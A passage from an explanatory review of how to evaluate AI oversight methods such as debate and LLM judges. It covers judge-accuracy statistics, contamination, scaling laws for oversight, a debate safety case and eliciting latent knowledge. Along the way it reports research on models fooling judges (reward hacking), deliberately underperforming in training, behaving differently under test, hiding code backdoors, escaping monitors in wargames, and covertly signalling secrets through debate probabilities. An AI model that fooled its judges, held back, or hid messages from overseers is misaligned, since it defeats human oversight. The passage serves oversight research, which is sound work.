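A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. With debate, the gpt-oss pair gained 1.4 points (interval −0.9 to 3.7) and the smaller Qwen pair lost 0.2 points (interval −3.4 to 3.1). Elasky and colleagues calculate that the experiment had 80% power only for differences of at least 3.3 points for the gpt-oss pair and 4.6 points for the Qwen pair. They conclude that debate brought no gain larger than about three to five points, but do not claim that it had no effect.

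To argue that two conditions are practically equal, the experimenter has to decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. In an *equivalence test*, the experimenter then checks whether the data rule out larger differences in both directions, commonly by requiring the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margin. For the gpt-oss pair, that interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.4 points, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing it could get either answer. Debate and consultancy would count as equivalent with a margin of five points, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of two.

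Equivalence matters when a developer wants to replace a procedure with one that uses fewer resources, for example by dropping the critic's rebuttals, or when an experimenter wants to show that stronger optimisation has not raised the false-pass rate. A non-significant increase on 50 questions would be very weak evidence that the rate has not risen.

The experimenter can check the whole procedure by comparing a system with itself. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test of this kind, on two samples from the same model, and fixes its equivalence margins in advance. If a procedure finds significant differences between identical systems much more than 5% of the time,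 its standard errors are too small.

### Measuring how well a judge classifies outputs

Suppose a judge approves 98% of correct outputs but also 60% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct, it gives these verdicts:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | 882 | 18 |
| **Wrong output** | 60 | 40 |

The judge is right 92.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 90% it would get by approving everything. Its F1 score is 0.96 for correct outputs and 0.51 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.73.

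Kenton and colleagues used another measure, the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of all outputs that the judge approves, and $a_c$ and $a_w$ the shares of correct and of wrong outputs that it approves. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (a_c - a_w)\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}}.$$

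The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In the example, the judge approves 94.2% of all outputs. Multiplying the difference between its two approval rates, 0.38, by the square root, about 1.28, gives a coefficient of 0.49.

Kenton and colleagues chose this measure because it uses all four cells of the table and depends less than accuracy does on the balance between correct and wrong outputs. It still depends on that balance somewhat, as does macro-F1. In the next table, the judge's two approval rates stay the same and only the share of correct outputs changes.

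| Correct outputs | Judge's accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 6% |
| 50% | 69% | 0.66 | 0.47 | 38% |
| 10% | 46% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 85% |

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation. During training, this correlation can fall because the model has learned to fool the judge, or because its answers have become less accurate for some other reason. To tell these apart, the experimenter should report how often the judge approves correct outputs and how often it approves wrong ones. If the approval rate for wrong outputs rises during training, the judge has become easier to fool on the answers it now sees.

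When a judge only approves or rejects, every wrong output it approves is a false pass. A developer therefore needs the last column of the table, which no other column can replace, as well as a summary of the judge's skill. The Matthews correlation is almost the same when 50% of outputs are correct as when 90% are, but at 50% more than a third of the approved outputs are wrong.

### Choosing questions and prompts after seeing results

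Selecting questions by their results can create a false appearance of improvement. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. The experimenter keeps the roughly 400 questions that the judge gets wrong, then shows it a debate on each. Even if the debates are useless, the judge will get about 240 of the 400 right on the second attempt, and its accuracy will appear to rise from 0% to 60%. To study hard questions, an experimenter should use one set of unaided verdicts to choose them and collect a new set on the chosen questions as the baseline.

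Excluding questions can also matter when the claimed error rate is low. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions, for reasons such as timeouts and answers that exceeded length limits, and compared conditions only on questions completed under every condition. Exclusions on this scale matter little for a gain of 14 points, but they could invalidate a claim that the false-pass rate is 1%. If 5% of questions are missing and all of them would have been false passes, the true rate is about 6%. The experimenter can report this worst case alongside the main result.

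Adjusting the game on the test questions inflates the measured accuracy, just as choosing the best checkpoint on them does. If an experimenter tries 20 versions of a debate and reports the one with the highest accuracy, part of its advantage will be luck, so the final version needs a test on new questions.

Elasky and colleagues rewrote their judge's prompt after reading debates in which the judge had turned against a correct solution. They suspected that the old prompt's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and check the solution independently had led the judge to invent errors. They expected the simpler prompt to help debate, but it helped consultancy more. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 for consultancy and from 0.833 to 0.847 for debate.

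If the researchers had tested only the first prompt, they would have reported twice the gain. They treat the smaller figure, 7.3 points, as the more reliable estimate for this pair. But they tested the new prompt on the same problems that had inspired it, so a new set of problems would give a fairer estimate.

### Judges and debaters who already know the answers

A judge's overall accuracy after a debate can be high even if it often errs on the questions it could not answer alone. Suppose the judge knows 80% of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest, which makes it right 90% of the time. If debate raises its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions from 50% to 80%, its overall accuracy rises to 96%. It is then wrong on 4% of all questions, but on 20% of the unfamiliar ones, which most resemble the questions developers would use debate for.

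The experimenter can first have the judge answer each question several times without help, then report results for familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. One attempt isn't enough, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Even three guesses will all be right one time in eight.

Training data can cause the same problem without anyone noticing. Elasky and colleagues took their programming problems from a dataset based on public contests, so the models may have seen some of the problems, and perhaps their solutions, during training. If the judge has memorised a solution, it can assess a program without a critic, and the experiment will underestimate what debate can add. If only the critic has memorised it, the critic can identify a wrong program by comparing it with that solution, and the experiment will overestimate how well critics do on new problems.

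Using the same questions for debate and consultancy doesn't control for remembered solutions, because they may help one more than the other. The best protection is to use problems published after every model in the experiment, including the judge, was trained. If there are too few, the experimenter can compare results on older and newer problems of similar difficulty. Changing the numbers or names in a problem is another check, although a model may still remember the method.

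### What to report

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guidance on automated tests of language models has three stages: defining the aim and choosing the test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A short checklist can follow the same order.

Before the test, record:

- the false-pass rate or difference that the experiment should be able to detect, and the number of questions this requires
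- the rule for excluding questions, and the margin for any claim of equivalence
- which questions are for adjusting the game and which are for the final test

While running it, record:

- the numbers of questions, groups of related questions, answers per question, training runs and model pairs
- every prompt and setting tried, including those that failed
- when the questions were published and when each model's training data ended

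In the results, give:

- the number of false passes found, the upper bound on their rate and the share of planted ones that the search caught
- the full table of the judge's verdicts on correct and wrong outputs
- intervals that allow for related answers and questions, with each training run shown separately
- every comparison made, whether or not it was significant
- separate results for questions that the judge could not answer alone

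## Applying results from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Judge-scored targets are meant for questions without an answer key, so developers have to infer that a target which produced correct outputs on questions with known answers will also do so on these. Testing more questions with known answers cannot justify this inference. If the false-pass rate on mathematics problems is 1%, and only a fifth of the questions in actual use are mathematics problems, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 80.2%, depending on the rate for the other questions.

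The inference assumes that:

- The uncheckable questions share whatever made the target work on the checkable ones. Debate, for example, needs false answers that an opponent can refute, and some questions have no answer key precisely because nobody can find a short refutation.
- The judge makes no new kinds of error. Someone who reliably spots mistakes in algebra may still fall for an attractive research plan.
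- The model is no further ahead of the judge than it was in the experiment.
- The model behaves the same way when nobody is checking its answers.

Abilities carry over at least partly between checkable and uncheckable tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on mathematics problems with known answers raised the model's win rate on open-ended requests from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on chat requests instead, with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. A model that another group had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%.

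A language model chose the winners behind these win rates, so the gap may partly reflect answers that it rated higher but that were no more correct. In the other direction, training on chat requests raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% reached by training on checked mathematics answers. Neither result shows that a judge's reliability carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which the inference about false passes assumes.

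### Measuring oversight as the ability gap grows

The assumption about the ability gap is the easiest to study, because experimenters can pair models of different strengths. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from succeeding. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time.

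| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to vote out one hidden killer | Helps both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks between two debaters' answers | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | Helps the opponent more | 10.0% |
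| Wargames | A monitor tries to prevent an AI's escape in a role-played story | Helps the monitor but not the AI | 9.4% |

The debate figure is the highest, but a judge choosing at random would get 50%, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

These estimates already include help from intermediate models, where an overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Suppose an overseer has an even chance against an opponent 400 points above it, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. With one intermediate model halfway up, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the chance that all three steps succeed falls to 56%, so adding more models eventually stops helping. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that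 a model that has lost to its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next one.

The models in the experiment had ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Even if the weakest model were the overseer, an opponent 400 points above it would be 126 points stronger than the strongest model in the data. Engels and colleagues estimated the success rates by extending straight lines beyond the measured ratings and assuming that no rating levels off. If the slope of the opponent's line is wrong by 0.5, its rating 400 points further along is wrong by 200 points. A contest that appears even could then be one that the overseer wins only 24% of the time.

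Two results suggest that the lines will bend. In a simple counting game that Engels and colleagues tried first, ratings levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, while the working faults were no harder to detect. That advantage should stop growing once models can nearly always write a working fault.

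In debate, judges with greater general ability did better on three of the four question sets but hardly any better on the fourth, and each set had only 20 questions. The flat line for debaters is less reassuring than it looks, because one debater always defends the right answer and greater persuasiveness therefore helps the right answer as well as the wrong one. Engels and colleagues instructed the opponents to win but did not train them to, so overseers might do worse against a trained opponent.

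### A safety case as a chain of claims

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to justify before relying on debate. They imagine an AI research agent that works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours and then sends back a paper. Another copy of the model, trained as a checker, debates the paper's soundness several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. They then reset the datacentre.

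| Claim | What an experiment can test | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Whether more training still raises the reward | That the model has not left better strategies untried |
| At such an equilibrium, the system is nearly always correct | How accurate human judges are where answers are known | That they are as accurate elsewhere, and that the debate rules favour the truth |
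| The error rate stays low in use | Whether retraining keeps up when the questions change | That the reward still tracks correctness on the new questions |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Whether staff follow the rules on isolation and resets | How many bad actions serious sabotage would take |

The argument fails if any of its four claims is false. A developer who is 90% confident in each claim, assuming the others hold, should be only 66% confident in all four.

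Earlier debate experiments bear most directly on the claim about correctness, which has several parts. Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete process in which debaters write out every argument and counterargument and a human judge assesses each branch. This would take far too long to run, so the developer needs a proof that a single debate reaches nearly the same answer. The developer must also argue that the complete process would find the truth. It might not if, for example, a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches and no judge sees both.

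Buhl and colleagues expect the human judges' random errors to cancel out over a long training run, but systematic errors would teach the model something false. A developer could look for systematic errors by running trial debates in mathematics, though they warn that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked. On those questions, a developer could check for known human biases but could still miss unknown ones.

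The last claim turns an error rate into a number of bad actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average, so the developer must show that serious sabotage would need many more than ten. But the average would also be 1% if all 1,000 actions were bad in one run out of every hundred and none were bad in the others. The developer therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on their average. Buhl and colleagues also warn that the agent might coordinate its errors across separate runs despite the resets.

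Buhl and colleagues do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. They left the evidence for some claims blank, including the claim that small differences between debate and the complete process would not change the answer.

### Training has to try the better answers

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. If a correct argument turns up once in a million attempts, a run with 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of producing it. The reward may stop rising because the model has found the best strategy or because it has never tried a better one, and a graph of the reward would look the same in both cases.

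A model could also avoid a strategy deliberately, which is the exploration hacking that Buhl and colleagues worry about. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in training. Current models sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their situation.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks. One is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, that debater probably was not neglecting a better strategy. This assumes the opponent is performing as well as it can, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same model. Another check is to draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much a thorough search should gain. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust check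 a major gap in their argument.

More exploration is useful only if the target is good, because a thorough search also finds more false passes.

### Learning the truth or learning the judge

A model that explores fully and always satisfies a perfect judge in training may still learn something other than what its developers intended. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee that a model will do this.

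In one of their examples, a model learns to say whether programs are correct, and an engineer supplies the feedback. Let $Y(x)$ be the truth about program $x$ and $E(x)$ the engineer's verdict, and suppose that

$$E(x) = Y(x) \quad \text{for every training program } x.$$

A model that reports $Y(x)$ and a model that predicts $E(x)$ both get full reward. If the engineer later misses a subtle bug, the first model will report the bug and the second will call the program correct.

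According to the theorem, if the evaluator is always right in training but errs somewhere outside it, the training method *may* produce a model that predicts the evaluator. This assumes that the method does not favour any model over another that does equally well in training. The title therefore overstates the result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that honesty is impossible or how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods tend to favour simpler patterns, and in a given case the truth might be simpler to learn than the engineer's habits. The theorem also does not cover methods that choose between models by inspecting their internal workings.

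A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every model that is optimal under all conditions learns to predict the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, the model gets more reward for calling programs with that bug correct than for calling them incorrect. Random mistakes do less harm because the model cannot predict them, so honest answers may still get the most reward.

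Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. They treat an answer as honest if the model considers it the most probable one. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires, among other conditions, that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward.

An experimenter can tell an honest model from one that predicts its training judge by using questions where the judge is wrong and someone better informed is right, as in sandwiching. A model that repeats the judge's mistakes has learned to predict the judge, but one that avoids them might be either honest or giving the answers that experts would give. These last two would differ on questions that are too hard for the experts.

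*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the general problem rather than this theorem. It proposes a predictor that describes observable and hidden facts in the same language and states the hidden facts its explanations rely on. Training penalises an explanation whose stated probabilities do not support its conclusion. Many wrong sets of answers can be consistent, as the example of ten unrelated questions showed, so the proposal also depends on training data to connect the statements to the world. The paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully resolved. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

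Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a model one-digit additions with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was right. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator stricter than any in training. Average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without these descriptions, but in three of the nine training runs the model failed to learn the intended behaviour.

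The test was a small step beyond the training conditions. In training, a model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it. Rejecting the sum therefore already earned more whenever the reward for accepting it was below 1, and the test only continued that pattern. On an uncheckable question, the model would have to work out what a perfect evaluator would conclude, and developers could not check whether it had.

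### Delayed answers, experts, wider gaps and audits

Developers can reduce their reliance on these assumptions in several ways.

| Response | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answers arrive later | Questions that nobody could check when the model answered | Questions that the world never settles |
| Experts with far more time | Realistic tasks that an ordinary judge cannot assess | Errors that the experts miss as well |
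| Deliberately wider ability gaps | A measured trend in place of a guess | Abilities that no current model has |
| Random audits in use | The actual questions and the model's ordinary behaviour | Rare failures, and errors that auditors cannot recognise |

Friedl and colleagues give the discovery of Neptune as an example of a delayed answer. Astronomers had predicted its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it by telescope about one degree from where they expected. A developer could similarly record a model's answers and the judge's verdicts on experiments that have not yet finished, then compare them with the results. The developer should choose the questions in advance and count those that never get an answer, because questions that are answered quickly may be easier. By the time the results arrive, the developer may be using a newer model,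 and the measured error rate might not apply to it.

Experts do not have to wait for events, but their time is expensive. Buhl and colleagues consider research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. If checking one answer takes ten working days, one person would need about 13 years to check the 300 answers required for a 1% bound. A 10% bound requires only 30 answers, which would take a little over a year.

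An experimenter can widen the ability gap by using a weaker judge than developers would use in practice, as Kenton and colleagues did when they removed their judge's private reasoning. A fitted trend deserves more trust if it predicts results that the experimenter held back. For example, one could fit the lines to pairs of Engels and colleagues' models that are less than 150 points apart, then predict the results for wider gaps. Even a successful prediction would cover only the range of existing models. A weak model may also make different mistakes from a human judge, so the same gap in ability need not produce the same errors.

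Audits sample the system's real work, so they do not require a stand-in task. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and auditors check a random 2%. If they recognise every error they see, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one, but people may already have used most of the 100 wrong outputs. If only one output is wrong and it is disastrous, the auditors have a 2% chance of checking it. Audits therefore suit settings where single errors do little damage. The auditors should draw the sample after the model has answered, so that its answers cannot depend on which ones they check.

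The safety case of Buhl and colleagues uses a debate about every answer, rather than only a sample, and regularly retrains the model on the verdicts. This can correct a model that has drifted from what the judge rewards, but it cannot correct the judge's own systematic errors, because the retraining uses the same kind of verdict. An audit adds independent evidence only if the auditors have a better way of finding the truth than the judge had, such as much more time or a result that has since become available.

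### Correct answers that disclose too much

A debate can reach the right verdict through accurate statements and still have an effect its developers did not want. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage.

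In one form of debate, a player reports a probability in each round, a random draw based on that probability determines the next entry in the transcript, and an opponent may challenge inaccurate reports. The rules have to allow small errors, since even honest players can only estimate the probabilities. But a player can use these small errors to signal a secret. Suppose the true probability is always 50%, and the player reports 51% to signal one secret and 49% to signal another. After 100 rounds, an observer who counts the outcomes can guess the secret correctly 58% of the time. After 10,000 rounds, the observer will be right 98% of the time.

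Holland and colleagues prove that, in their model, a player can disclose substantial information this way and still win about as often as an honest player. They propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds, which exposes a consistent bias but gives the judge more to check. This protects against the method they studied but does not make the transcript confidential. Their results are theoretical, and they did not test whether trained models learn to disclose information this way.
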